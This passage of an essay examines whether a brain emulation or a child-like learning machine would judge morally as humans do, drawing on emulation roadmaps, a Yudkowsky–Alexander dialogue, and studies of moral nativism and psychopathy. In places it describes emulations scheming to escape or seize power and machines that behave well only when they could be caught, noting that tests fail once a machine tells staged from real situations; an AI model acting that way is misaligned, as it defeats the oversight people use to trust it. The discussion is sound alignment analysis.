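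Maria's moral judgement may also depend on her body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs the brain and only some parts of the body. They informally estimate that an emulation is "somewhat likely" to need the body's chemical environment, including hormones and nutrients, and "very likely" to need chemical messengers in the brain that nobody had yet discovered. Researchers in 2008 knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond and that affect mood, learning and perception. If a copy simulated these chemicals badly, it might still remember the piano perfectly but not feel the anger.

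The rest of the body looks easier to simulate. The roadmap estimates that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer, whereas neurons fire within milliseconds. Engineers could perhaps give Maria's copy a generic spinal cord, without the circuits hers has learned. The copy might then need months to learn to control its simulated body, but people with spinal injuries remain the same people.

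If engineers left out the brain's slower processes, the mistake might not show for a while. Neurons grow and lose branches over months, and some parts of an adult brain form new neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably do without new neurons if it ran for only a few days and did not need long-term memory or adaptation. Such a copy might give all of Maria's verdicts this week but be unable to change its mind as she does. If her brother explained that he had sold the piano to pay for the funeral, Maria might soften over the following year while the copy stayed angry.

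A copy that lacked something essential would be a failed emulation, so its mistakes would not refute the claim that a true emulation preserves the brain's organisation. They would matter if they showed that no computer could ever run a true emulation. According to the roadmap, a computer probably could, but the evidence it gives on how much detail an emulation needs is mainly a poll of people who were already interested in trying to build one.

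### How far emulation has come

Better evidence might come from emulating small animals. The tiny nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Bradley and Saad (2025) report in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that simulations of the worm's whole brain have only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviour. One reason may be that the map does not show how strongly or quickly each cell responds. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed electrical recordings from the worm's neurons, which are small and hard to study.

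Work on larger brains has mostly produced either accurate maps or very large simulations. In 2020 researchers at Google and their collaborators published a map of the central part of a fruit fly's brain, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections. Another consortium has since mapped a whole fly brain. The Google researchers then turned to the mouse hippocampus, which has about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the animal's total. Other researchers have used a supercomputer to simulate a model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons. The model represented the cerebellum only at rest, ran 600 times slower than a real one, and was not a copy of any particular person's.

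Bradley and Saad call progress towards detailed human emulations "modest" and say such emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive. They also point out that AI could speed up the work by automating parts of it, such as reconstructing neurons from images. The roadmap is old enough that a group at Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, is preparing a substantially revised edition.

### How a copy's circumstances could change its judgement

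A perfect emulation of Maria would judge as she would in the same circumstances, but its circumstances would differ from hers as soon as the computer started.

A copy could run faster than the brain it came from. At 10,000 times the speed, a one-minute wait for a friend's reply would last almost a week for the copy. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) mentions running an emulation at this speed until it goes insane as one way to turn it against its original. Isolation would add to the harm. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement start to think and perceive less well within a few days, and the copy would experience three days in 26 seconds.

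Power could change the copy too. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that nobody should trust an emulation with superhuman abilities just because the original behaved well. Laws and other people keep most of us in check, and someone who escaped those checks might become a tyrant, or at least a well-meaning autocrat who tried to manage everybody's life. Maria's decades of kindness on a hospital ward are good evidence of how she treats patients, but not of what she would do if nobody could stop her.

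Her copy might also be one of thousands. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of many volunteers and puts her to work. The company erases her memories, resets her to the state in which she works best, and creates short-lived copies to solve parts of a problem. It also finds that betrayal, bereavement or exclusion can turn her against the goals it wants her to have, and it adjusts her until this mostly stops. Bradley and Saad invented the story to argue that such treatment would be gravely wrong, so it is not evidence of how emulations would behave. But it describes situations that no human has been in. If Maria had promised to look after a neighbour's dog and then woke up as 500 copies, she could not work out from her existing views on promises which copy had to do it.

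An emulation would change over time even if everyone treated it well. Wyeth expects a copy to drift from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it, and he thinks the copy would have to keep studying the original to know what she wanted. A commenter on his essay said that his own values had changed in ten years, so a much faster copy of him would soon diverge. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The commenter objected that people naturally approve of whatever they value now, and said he could imagine a version of himself, centuries on, that he would find horrifying.

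Wyeth also said that adults' values are fairly stable, which seems true over an ordinary lifetime. But a copy running at 10,000 times human speed would live through 10,000 years in one calendar year, and nobody has seen what that does to a person's morals. Even a flawless copy's values could change, since Maria's would presumably change just as much if she lived that long. An emulation in strange circumstances might therefore show quite accurately what Maria would come to think, but be a poor guide to what she thinks today.

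### Judging like the original and caring about her

Wyeth's main concern is whether an emulation would be loyal to the person it came from. He defines two claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even serve the desires she had before the copying, including desires that concern only her own well-being.

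He is confident of the weak claim and says he has never seen a solid argument against it. He expects that if a typical person's emulation had a comfortable virtual life and somehow gained control of the world, it would protect the original and improve her life. His reasons come mostly from his own feelings. He says he cares about future versions of himself whether they run on cells or on computers, and he believes that as an emulation he would be sentimental about his original. He also cannot imagine hating his past self enough to kill him. This is thin evidence because it is one person's forecast of how he would feel in a situation nobody has experienced. People also often neglect their own later selves, for example by smoking. Still, the weak claim is modest, and most people probably would hesitate to harm someone who shared their childhood.

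Wyeth thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people but not all. Coercion is one counterexample. Torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original, and milder mistreatment might be enough in some cases. If Maria forced her copy to work without pause or reward, it might scheme to escape and take over her life, which it would remember as its own. Wyeth thinks such cases could be rare if people treated emulations decently. He worries more about drift, which he suspects would eventually reduce strong sufficiency to weak sufficiency, or to something worse.

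A different problem comes from values that refer to oneself, which philosophers call indexical. Wyeth, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. Suppose Maria wants to be the one who raises her orphaned granddaughter. Her copy, who has the same memories, also wants to be the one who raises the girl. Each thinks "I should do it", but "I" refers to a different person each time, so they could come into conflict even if they shared every general moral principle.

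A more exact copy would make this conflict worse, because it would reproduce Maria's attachment at full strength. The copy would serve Maria only if the wish it took from her stayed fixed on her. Maria would have to regard the copy as herself to be content with its success. Wyeth thinks some people could do this, but not those whose values are strongly indexical. A commenter asked what his plan offered people who want power for themselves and not for a copy.

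So an emulation can judge as its original does without caring much about her. Dearnaley similarly argues that having human desires is very different from wanting other humans to get what they desire, which we call love when people feel it for each other. Most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which an emulation would inherit, but they also look after themselves. A faithful copy of a selfish man would put its own interests first, even though it might well agree with him that selfishness is wrong.

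The argument from copying a brain therefore does not depend on either form of upload sufficiency. Even if every emulation betrayed its original, it could still make human moral judgements, since people often betray each other. The argument also does not depend on Wyeth's converse claim, upload necessity, which is roughly that aligning a smarter agent with a person requires, in effect, emulating that person.

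### Copying without understanding

If the argument succeeds, being artificial does not rule out human moral judgement. Someone who denies that a particular machine can judge as people do would then have to identify something else it lacks, such as innate human drives or memories of a human life.

The argument does not show that engineers could give a machine those things in any other way. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that emulating a brain requires a record of its parts and of the local rules by which they affect one another, but not knowledge of what the parts are for. They think that researchers could know everything about the components and still not see how these produce intelligence. Similarly, a locksmith who copies a key without knowing which door it opens has not shown that he could open the door with a piece of wire.

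In practice, researchers would need to understand some of what they were copying, if only to decide what to record and to check that the emulation worked. But they could copy whatever makes Maria care about fairness without finding out what it was. Engineers who wanted to make a learner care about fairness without copying a brain would need another method.

A working emulation might help them to find one. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be ideal for experiments in neuroscience. Researchers could switch off one circuit at a time in Maria's copy, ask about the piano again, and see whether the verdict changed. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggested editing a copied mind until it was safe, though he admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something close to a person. An accurate copy would give the same answer as Maria if researchers asked it whether such experiments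 were wrong.

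## From a copied brain to a learner built like one

Engineers could start with a child's mind and bring it up, rather than copy an adult's brain. Turing (1950) proposed this in the paper that introduced his imitation game.

### Turing's child machine

Turing first estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work. Programming a child's mind and educating it seemed quicker to him. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something similar would be easy to program.

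He expected the first child programs to fail, and compared the search for a good one to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponded to hereditary material, a change in that structure to a mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought an experimenter should be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

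The machine's education would differ from a child's. It could not fill the coal scuttle if it had no legs, and other children would make fun of it at school. Turing was not too concerned about this, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had learned a great deal once she and her teacher could communicate. He saw more difficulty in relying on rewards and punishments. If a teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. So the machine would also need what Turing called "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

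One of Turing's possible designs shows how much the learner's construction matters. The machine stores statements and carries out an order as soon as it classes it as "well established". If it has established that the teacher said "Do your homework now", and that everything the teacher says is true, it starts its homework. Many schoolchildren accept both statements and still don't start. The machine obeys because its designer built in a link between accepting an order and acting on it, which teaching could not have created.

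Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and he did not discuss whether it would be a good person. Others have since applied his idea of raising a machine like a child to values. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that anyone who wants robots to share human goals should look at the parents, grandparents and teachers who raise children. The idea is still current in 2026. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, also favours thinking of AI as a child to raise rather than an enemy to contain. How far an upbringing could succeed depends on how much the child's brain, which Turing compared to a notebook, already contains at birth.

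### What Alexander asked and what Yudkowsky heard

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why most children come to dislike stealing itself. Alexander wondered if evolution had given children a tendency to take punishment as a moral lesson. Yudkowsky thought it had given them something like this, but he also thought so much else would go wrong with an AI that matching children in one or even three respects would not be enough.

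Yudkowsky compared upbringing to cold weather. Some animals grow a thicker coat when it gets cold, but the cold does not contain the instructions for making fur. An animal that thickens its coat only in the cold needs more inborn machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also sense the temperature. A different species in the same cold may grow no extra fur. Yudkowsky argued that a kind upbringing similarly prompts a child to assemble a conscience out of parts that humans already have.

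The analogy fits some things children acquire better than others. Children also learn to read and play chess, and nobody thinks evolution prepared special parts for chess. If morality is more like chess than like fur, a capable learner of another design might learn it. But a child also needs a reason to care about chess, and the rules do not provide one.

Alexander's question about a machine with a brain's structure and a child's training data rested on a simple picture of learning. He described both brains and AI systems as a "blob of compute" that has structural parameters and learns from data. He reasoned that evolution had done whatever it did for humans by setting those parameters. If a machine had the same parameters and data, nothing seemed left to make it learn "don't get caught" instead of "don't steal". Yudkowsky found it so obvious that the machine would not turn out like a child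 that he first checked whether Alexander agreed.

Alexander and Yudkowsky had different machines in mind. Alexander took having the same structure to mean having everything evolution had put into the brain, including its way of learning and its inborn reactions. Yudkowsky pictured a large artificial network that would learn from a human lifetime of sights and sounds by gradient descent, the automatic procedure also used in pretraining. He replied that such a dataset "ain't even formatted right for gradient descent". The procedure needs a score to improve, and the sights and sounds of a childhood don't include one. When a boy pushes his sister over, he sees her fall and hears her cry, but nothing he sees or hears is a score for how bad the push was, so his own brain has to supply the reaction.

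Yudkowsky's remark is slightly overstated, because engineers could train the network to predict what the boy will see and hear next, and could score its predictions using only the recording. But even predicting the sister's tears perfectly would give the network no reason to prevent them.

Alexander then realized that he had mistakenly merged two kinds of learning. In humans, evolution shapes the brain over many generations, and a different process fills it in during childhood. In an AI system, he said, one procedure does both jobs in the same step. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion, but said he did not expect human-level AI to come entirely from systems that learn this way. Alexander's original claim is still nearly true by definition if "same" means what he first took it to mean, but it doesn't apply to the networks that engineers actually train.

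### The argument from structure and experience

One can write out Alexander's reasoning as follows:

1. A person's moral judgement results from the structure her brain starts with and the experience it then has.
2. Engineers could give a machine the same starting structure.
3. They could give it the same experience.
4. So the machine would come to judge as the person does.

The first premise is hard to deny if "structure" includes drives and ways of learning, and "experience" includes everything that happens to the brain. Chance also plays a part, since identical twins from the same home can disagree about right and wrong. So at best, the machine would judge like one of the people who could have grown up from the same starting point.

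A standard neural network trained on a large body of text has neither the brain's structure nor a human childhood, so the second and third premises don't describe it. The first is still true, but it is about people, so nothing follows about how the network will judge. A different structure with different experience might still produce the same judgements, just as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 both make 7, but showing that it does would require a separate argument.

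Restoring only the experience would not be enough either. The family cat also grew up in Maria's childhood home, but we wouldn't expect it to judge questions of inheritance as she does, because it doesn't have a human brain.

### Two rules that fit the same childhood

The stealing example shows why the structure matters so much. Leo is five, and his parents punish him whenever they discover that he has taken something. He could learn either of two rules:

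- Rule A: never take what belongs to someone else.
- Rule B: never take what belongs to someone else if anyone could find out.

| Situation | Rule A | Rule B | If Leo takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| His mother is watching | Leave it | Leave it | She punishes him |
| He is alone, but his sister will miss her chocolate | Leave it | Leave it | His parents punish him later |
| Nobody could ever find out | Leave it | Take it | His parents do nothing |

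The rules disagree only in the last row, and by definition his parents never learn of such a case. Suppose Leo has been through 1,000 cases of the first two kinds. Both rules fit all of them equally well, so by the ordinary rule for updating probabilities:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × 1

If he began by leaning towards B, he would still lean towards B after a million cases, so whatever settles the choice must come from Leo. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions. He took this as a reason to search at random, but it is a drawback for a parent who cares which solution the child has found.

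Alexander suggested how a child could end up with Rule A without any moral instincts. A five-year-old tries stealing when he thinks nobody will know, but five-year-olds are bad at this, and he gets caught. His brain learns "never steal" and doesn't reconsider the rule when he is older and could get away with it. Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn in this way never to press a red button, and never discover that pressing it is fine if he also presses a blue one. For theft, though, he thought experimental psychology gave every reason to expect inborn machinery.

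Yudkowsky gave two pieces of evidence. The first is that the Soviet Union tried to raise selfless citizens by training children in particular ways, but they turned out like ordinary humans. If Anyone Builds It makes the same point, and adds that culture matters, though not enough to remake human nature. The Soviet effort was a poor experiment because the state changed many things at once, and its failure shows only that its own methods did not make people selfless. The second comes from laboratory puzzles. People are bad at checking an abstract rule about letters and numbers on cards, but much better when a rule with the same logic is about catching cheats. The usual explanation, he said, is that humans have built-in cheater detectors. This is better evidence, although people also get much more practice with cheats than with lettered cards.

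Even if Alexander's story is right, it relies on the child's built-in tendency to stop experimenting, which a machine might not share. Engineers often make a learner keep trying new actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor strategy, and such a learner is more likely to find the exception to "never steal".

Neural networks seem to prefer simple rules, which might also help, but this preference could lead to either Rule A or Rule B, depending on which ideas the learner already had. Rule A is shorter than Rule B. But Leo's parents also punish lying, hitting and drawing on the walls, and a learner that already had the idea of punishment might find "avoid punishment" simpler than a long list of things never to do.

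Unlike either of these tendencies, inborn feelings can affect what experience a learner has, as well as what he makes of it. Suppose Leo secretly eats his sister's chocolate, and nobody suspects him. She cries, and he feels awful. He has had a lesson about a theft that his parents knew nothing about, and the lesson counts against Rule B. A camera on Leo's head would record his sister crying but not his feeling, so a machine trained on the recording would not have had the same experience as Leo after all.

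Real children probably learn a mixture of the two rules. Yudkowsky thought humans do have an imperfect "unless I get caught" term, which shows when children test what they can get away with. He speculated that a child who never suffers for being bad might conclude that he is a spoiled aristocrat and behave like one as an adult, though he admitted he was no expert on child development.

Leo's parents can also tell him that stealing is wrong even when nobody finds out, using one of Turing's unemotional channels to teach him about the missing case. Leo then knows the right answer to a question about secret theft, but someone who follows Rule B can also give that answer and take the chocolate later. Engineers can also let a machine think it is alone and watch what it does. This works until the machine can tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

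### How much the genome could hold

If built-in tendencies matter this much, it is worth asking how many of them evolution could have built in. Yudkowsky made a rough estimate when Alexander asked him how evolution differs from gradient descent. DNA is a string of units called base pairs, each of which can take one of four values, so each holds two bits of information:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

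He assumed that 90 per cent of this is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of that governs how the brain wires itself. This left 7.5 megabytes for the brain's whole inborn design.

The first figure is sound. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* starts from 3.1 billion base pairs and gets 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Dynomight points out that a person has two versions of each base pair, but the versions are so alike that the second adds little information.

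The next step is much less certain. About 8 per cent of human DNA has stayed similar across mammals, which suggests that it does something useful. The ENCODE research project found some biochemical activity in about 80 per cent, though many biologists doubt that all this activity has a function. Yudkowsky assumed, without giving a reason, that a tenth of the useful DNA wires the brain. That would be about 6 megabytes using the first figure and about 60 using the second.

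He had once tried to derive a ceiling for the whole genome. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he argued that natural selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they appear, and that removing each one requires a death. With about one mutation per 100 million bases in each generation, mammals could then maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. The argument failed because one death can remove several harmful mutations at once, since animals with many of them are more likely to die than animals with few. The 7.5-megabyte estimate does not depend on this ceiling, but no firm limit supports it either.

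The estimate does show that genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections. Yudkowsky put the number of synapses at 100 trillion. Even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than a million times his estimate and over 16,000 times the whole genome. Genes could not encode Maria's opinion about the piano either. Evolution had to supply rules, and most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and learning under those rules.

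This does not show that morality is mostly learned, because 7.5 megabytes leaves plenty of room for drives. As plain text, it would fill about a dozen novels. A drive may also take up very little space. Yudkowsky suggested that our ancestors already predicted other people by running their own brains as though they were the other person. Evolution would then have needed only very simple circuits to make them feel a little of what they were imagining, which would explain why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on his foot. This is a guess about how empathy evolved, but it explains how a small inborn difference could have large effects on what a child learns.

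A small design may still be hard to find. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could say how empathy arises from the wiring instructions in the genes. The 7.5-megabyte estimate also leaves out the living cell that reads the DNA, so an engineer might have to write far more than that to get the same result.

He used the figure to contrast evolution with gradient descent, not to measure how much morality is inborn. He argued that evolution could write only a little into each brain, through one random mutation at a time, while gradient descent adjusts an enormous number of parameters directly, so he expected the two processes to produce very different minds. The minds do seem likely to work differently inside, but it is less clear that they would judge theft differently.

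### Between a copied brain and a standard network

Alexander asked why engineers could not study how evolution had implemented human morality and then build an AI to the same design. Yudkowsky said this would not work with anything like current methods. He said human morality came out of a long arms race between cheats and people who tried to detect them, so the way to get humans again would be to "rerun something a lot like Earth". But engineers can copy a design without repeating the process that produced it. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows this design well enough to build it.

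Several machines are possible between Maria's copy and a standard network. Suppose someone had scanned Maria's brain on the day she was born, and her parents had raised the copy in an artificial body. Both premises would nearly hold. The copy would have her drives and her way of learning, provided that it also reproduced the way a baby's brain grows, since most of the brain's connections form after birth. It would probably develop an ordinary conscience, as a twin sister would, though it and Maria might disagree about the piano. The upbringing could still go wrong. Turing raised the problem of the other children half in jest, and a child whom nobody would play with might learn odd lessons about fairness.

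An engineered learner with human drives is a harder case than a copied brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes expects future AI to use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, but he does not mean that it would be an emulation or even have human-like drives. Engineers who tried to add those drives would probably miss some, and they might deliberately leave out others that seem undesirable, such as jealousy. If a child's sense of fairness grows out of the same reaction that makes him resent his sister's bigger slice of cake, a learner without jealousy might see nothing wrong with unequal slices. Anyone can predict roughly how a copied newborn would develop by looking at children, but to predict the effect of an edited set of drives, the engineers would need a theory of how drives and upbringing combine.

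The third machine learns as a brain does but has different drives. It might find it rewarding when a certain bank balance goes up, much as a child finds it rewarding when his mother smiles. Maria's parents bring it up with great affection. It learns exactly what they count as stealing, because people who notice missing money cause trouble, and it could explain to a younger child why stealing is wrong. But when it finds an account that nobody checks, it takes all the money, because nothing in its upbringing made it care about the owner.

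That outcome is likely but not certain, because the machine might also have picked up honest habits that outlasted their usefulness, as Alexander's five-year-old did. Some families have tried something similar with chimpanzees, raising them from infancy as if they were children, and the animals did not turn into people. This is weak evidence about a machine that could follow what a family tries to teach, because a chimpanzee cannot follow most of it.

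### Whether different learners could reach the same judgements

Today's networks might judge as people do even if they are not built like brains. Perhaps different designs reach the same judgements when their experience rules out most alternatives. Octopuses and mammals evolved separately, but both have eyes with lenses because light behaves the same way for both. Children and calculators also get the same answer to 7 × 8, although they work it out differently.

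Some evidence for this comes from neural networks. Networks that start with different random parameters often end up with similar internal features after learning from the same images. Image networks learn to detect edges, as some cells in the visual cortex of mammals do. The transformer, which engineers first designed for language, also learned to recognise images and process sound with few changes. When someone loses a sense, the brain areas that served it can also take on other work. So a learner's design may matter less, and its experience more, than Yudkowsky's fur coat example suggests.

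Yudkowsky himself accepted a version of this when Alexander asked about an AI trained to play the video game Minecraft. He expected the AI to get very good at whatever its makers rewarded. As long as the tests matched the training, any tendency that got in the way would show up during training, and further training would remove it. The AI would still work nothing like a human player internally, and a clever opponent could probably find strange situations it misjudged. He thought this kind of training might even work for an AI with human-level general intelligence, if it could do no damage while it learned and its score captured everything its makers wanted. He did not think the tasks that matter for AI safety meet these conditions.

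Moral training does not easily meet them either. Every photograph contains edges, whatever sort of learner looks at it, but the difference between Leo's two rules does not appear in any of his punishments. With more of the same experience, two learners would agree about when parents get angry, but they could still plan to behave in opposite ways when the house is empty.

Even without secret thefts, experience leaves many cases undecided. Suppose that whether it is wrong to take something depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the owner agreed and whether somebody is starving. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. A learner that had seen 1,000 of the combinations would have to judge the other 99.9 per cent without having seen them. Two learners will judge them alike only if they have similar built-in tendencies. So when networks agree on new images, it shows that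 they share some tendencies with one another, and perhaps with animals that see, but not that they share human tendencies about promises or theft. People from different families mostly agree about theft, but they all have human brains, so their agreement is not evidence about learners built differently.

The reply is stronger if the learner gets people's own judgements as well as their punishments. When Leo's grandmother writes in her diary that she still feels ashamed of a theft nobody discovered, she supplies a verdict from the last row of the table, one that human drives helped to produce. A machine that read enough diaries might learn what evolution had to build into Leo. It would at least learn what people say about secret theft, though its conduct could still depend on what else its makers rewarded. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that ChatGPT seems to lead mentally unwell people deeper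 into psychosis, and takes this as a sign that trained AI ends up with values unlike ours. The cause might equally be that people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, and a person who depended on such rewards might learn to agree too.

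## How much of human morality is inborn

If human morality depends on inborn drives, as a liking for sugar does, human experience could teach a machine without those drives what people condemn but would give it no reason to care. The machine would be like a woman born without a sense of taste who has read every cookbook in the library. She would know which dishes people call sweet, and could probably guess right about unfamiliar ones, but she still wouldn't want pudding. If people instead learn their morality as they learn table manners, a capable machine with the same experience might learn it too.

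The claim that morality is inborn may mean that children are born with moral rules, or that they are born with drives that make them care about other people. If they are born with rules, a machine without those rules might misjudge cases that its training never covered. If they are born only with the drives, a machine without them might judge every case correctly and still do what it judged to be wrong.

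### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that some moral rules are inborn. He takes the idea from Noam Chomsky's account of language. Children learn to speak grammatically although nobody explains the rules to them, and most adults could not state those rules. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with some grammar, and Mikhail argues that the same is true of morality.

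On his account, someone who hears about an act first works out the order and causes of the events. She marks the effects as good or bad and infers which ones the agent intended. She applies rules only after this analysis. One rule forbids harming a person on purpose. Another, which philosophers call the principle of double effect, allows a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend, if the good outweighs it and there is no less harmful way to achieve the good.

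Marc Hauser, Mikhail and their co-authors (2007) looked for these rules in the verdicts of about 5,000 visitors to a website. In one case, Ned can turn a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where five people are standing. A heavy man is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. Oscar has the same choice, but a heavy object on his loop would stop the trolley, and a man is standing in front of the object. In both cases, turning the trolley kills one man and saves five people, but only Ned needs the man's body to stop it. Turning the trolley was acceptable to 56 per cent of participants in Ned's case and 72 per cent in Oscar's. Diverting a trolley onto an ordinary side track was acceptable to 85 per cent, and pushing a man in front of it to 12 per cent. Most participants could not explain why they had judged diverting the trolley and pushing the man differently.

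Mikhail's grammar predicts the difference between Ned and Oscar, but more than half of the participants let Ned use the man as a buffer, so the rule against this can't be very strict. The participants were also adults who had spent decades learning, so Mikhail's case for inborn rules depends more on young children. By about age four, children excuse some accidents. They also say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Parents often say "don't hit", but they rarely discuss the difference between a means and a side effect. Mikhail concludes that children hear too little to learn the rules they use.

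Babies have had little time to learn, so researchers test them for inborn moral preferences. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. Their analysis included 567 infants, and 49 per cent of those who saw the climbing scene chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. The original result is now weak evidence that babies prefer helpers, though they may still do so in other settings.

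### How a learner could infer the rules

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues doubt that children hear too little to learn moral rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), they argue that a sensible learner can learn a great deal from a few examples by noticing which kinds of examples never come up.

Suppose a child at nursery hears other children being told off for breaking toys. The rule might be "don't break toys", or it might be the broader "don't let toys get broken", which would also condemn a child who saw a toy about to fall and did nothing. Say there are 20 ways to break the narrow rule, and 40 ways to break the broad one, because it adds 20 ways of standing by. If the tellings-off are a random sample of violations, each particular case of breaking a toy has a 1 in 20 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and 1 in 40 under the broad one. So every example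 doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule:

odds of narrow against broad after n examples = odds beforehand × 2ⁿ

The odds that a rule forbids only what a person does, and not what they allow, rise 32-fold after five examples and 1,024-fold after ten. Without anyone explaining the difference between doing and allowing, the child has learned that it matters. Nichols and colleagues examined recordings of parents talking to children and found that the parents' prohibitions were almost all about what a child did, so they provide the kind of examples this learner needs.

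In their experiments, adults who saw a single violation of an unfamiliar rule assumed that the rule forbade producing an outcome but not allowing it. A nativist could say that this assumption is inborn. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested another explanation in 2017. They taught some participants three rules against producing an outcome, and others three rules that also forbade allowing it. When both groups then saw an example of a new rule, those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think that it also forbade allowing the outcome. If learning three rules can shift this assumption, ordinary experience with thousands of rules could have created it. However, the participants were adults who already understood what it means to allow something, so the experiment doesn't explain where a child gets that idea.

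The method can also lead to the wrong rule. Leo's punishments fit both "never steal" and "never steal if anyone could find out". The second rule forbids fewer acts, so a learner who treated the punishments as a random sample of forbidden acts would grow steadily more confident that secret theft is allowed. Leo avoids this mistake only if he realises that his parents can't punish what they don't know about. A clever machine could presumably realise this too, and so learn that its parents also disapprove of secret theft. But knowing that they disapprove would not by itself give it a reason to leave the chocolate alone.

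The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a position between these two. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she rejects the prevailing view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for handling rules. She thinks people inherit general ways of learning, which many animals share, and that children then build their explicit understanding of norms through contact with other people. If she is right, Mikhail's rules are learned, but this does not yet show whether the drives are learned or inborn.

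### Knowing that something is wrong without caring

Researchers can study psychopathy to see what happens to moral judgement when some of the usual drives are weak. Clinicians assess it with a checklist of 20 traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, each scored from 0 to 2. Researchers commonly count anyone who scores at least 30 out of 40 as a psychopath.

James Blair (1995) asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about acts such as hitting someone or talking in class. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as only a breach of the rules, which would be fine if the teacher allowed it. They did fail to distinguish hitting from talking in class, but they said that both would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

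In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to pick out the moral wrongs from a list of acts. They told the prisoners how many there were, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some individual psychopathic traits and his IQ did.

Studies disagree about whether psychopaths judge moral dilemmas differently from other people. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Hauser found that 14 psychopaths gave much the same verdicts as 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 24 psychopathic prisoners with 24 others and found the psychopaths readier to accept harming someone indirectly for a greater good. The 12 psychopaths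 with low anxiety were also readier to accept doing so directly. In a related study, psychopathic prisoners were more forgiving of people who had injured someone by accident, perhaps because the victim's pain bothered them less.

These groups are so small that either result could be due to chance. Other researchers later pooled the available studies and found correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. At a correlation of 0.2, differences in psychopathy account for about 4 per cent (0.2²) of the variation in judgement. Psychopaths differ from other people much more in their conduct than in their moral judgement.

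Psychopaths can apparently learn nearly all the ordinary moral verdicts while feeling much less concern for others than most people do. This is evidence against the idea that a learner must feel the usual sympathy to predict what people will condemn. Someone who thinks that judging requires feeling can still reply that psychopaths only know what others call wrong. The evidence also doesn't show that a machine with no human drives could do as well. Psychopaths have human brains, they feel pain and fear, and most of them want money and respect, so they can draw on plenty of their own experience to work out why a victim objects.

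### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns like a brain, thinks drives matter more than inborn rules. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, starts out producing useless signals and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, can act by itself, as when a mouse runs from a dark shape growing overhead, but it also supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks this is why animals with similar cortexes can grow up to want different things, such as social status for a human and buried nuts for a squirrel.

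In reinforcement learning, a learner tries different actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely to be repeated. A person's wish to get out of debt grows out of innate drives combined with what the person has learned. The wish itself is not innate, because genes don't encode the concept of debt.

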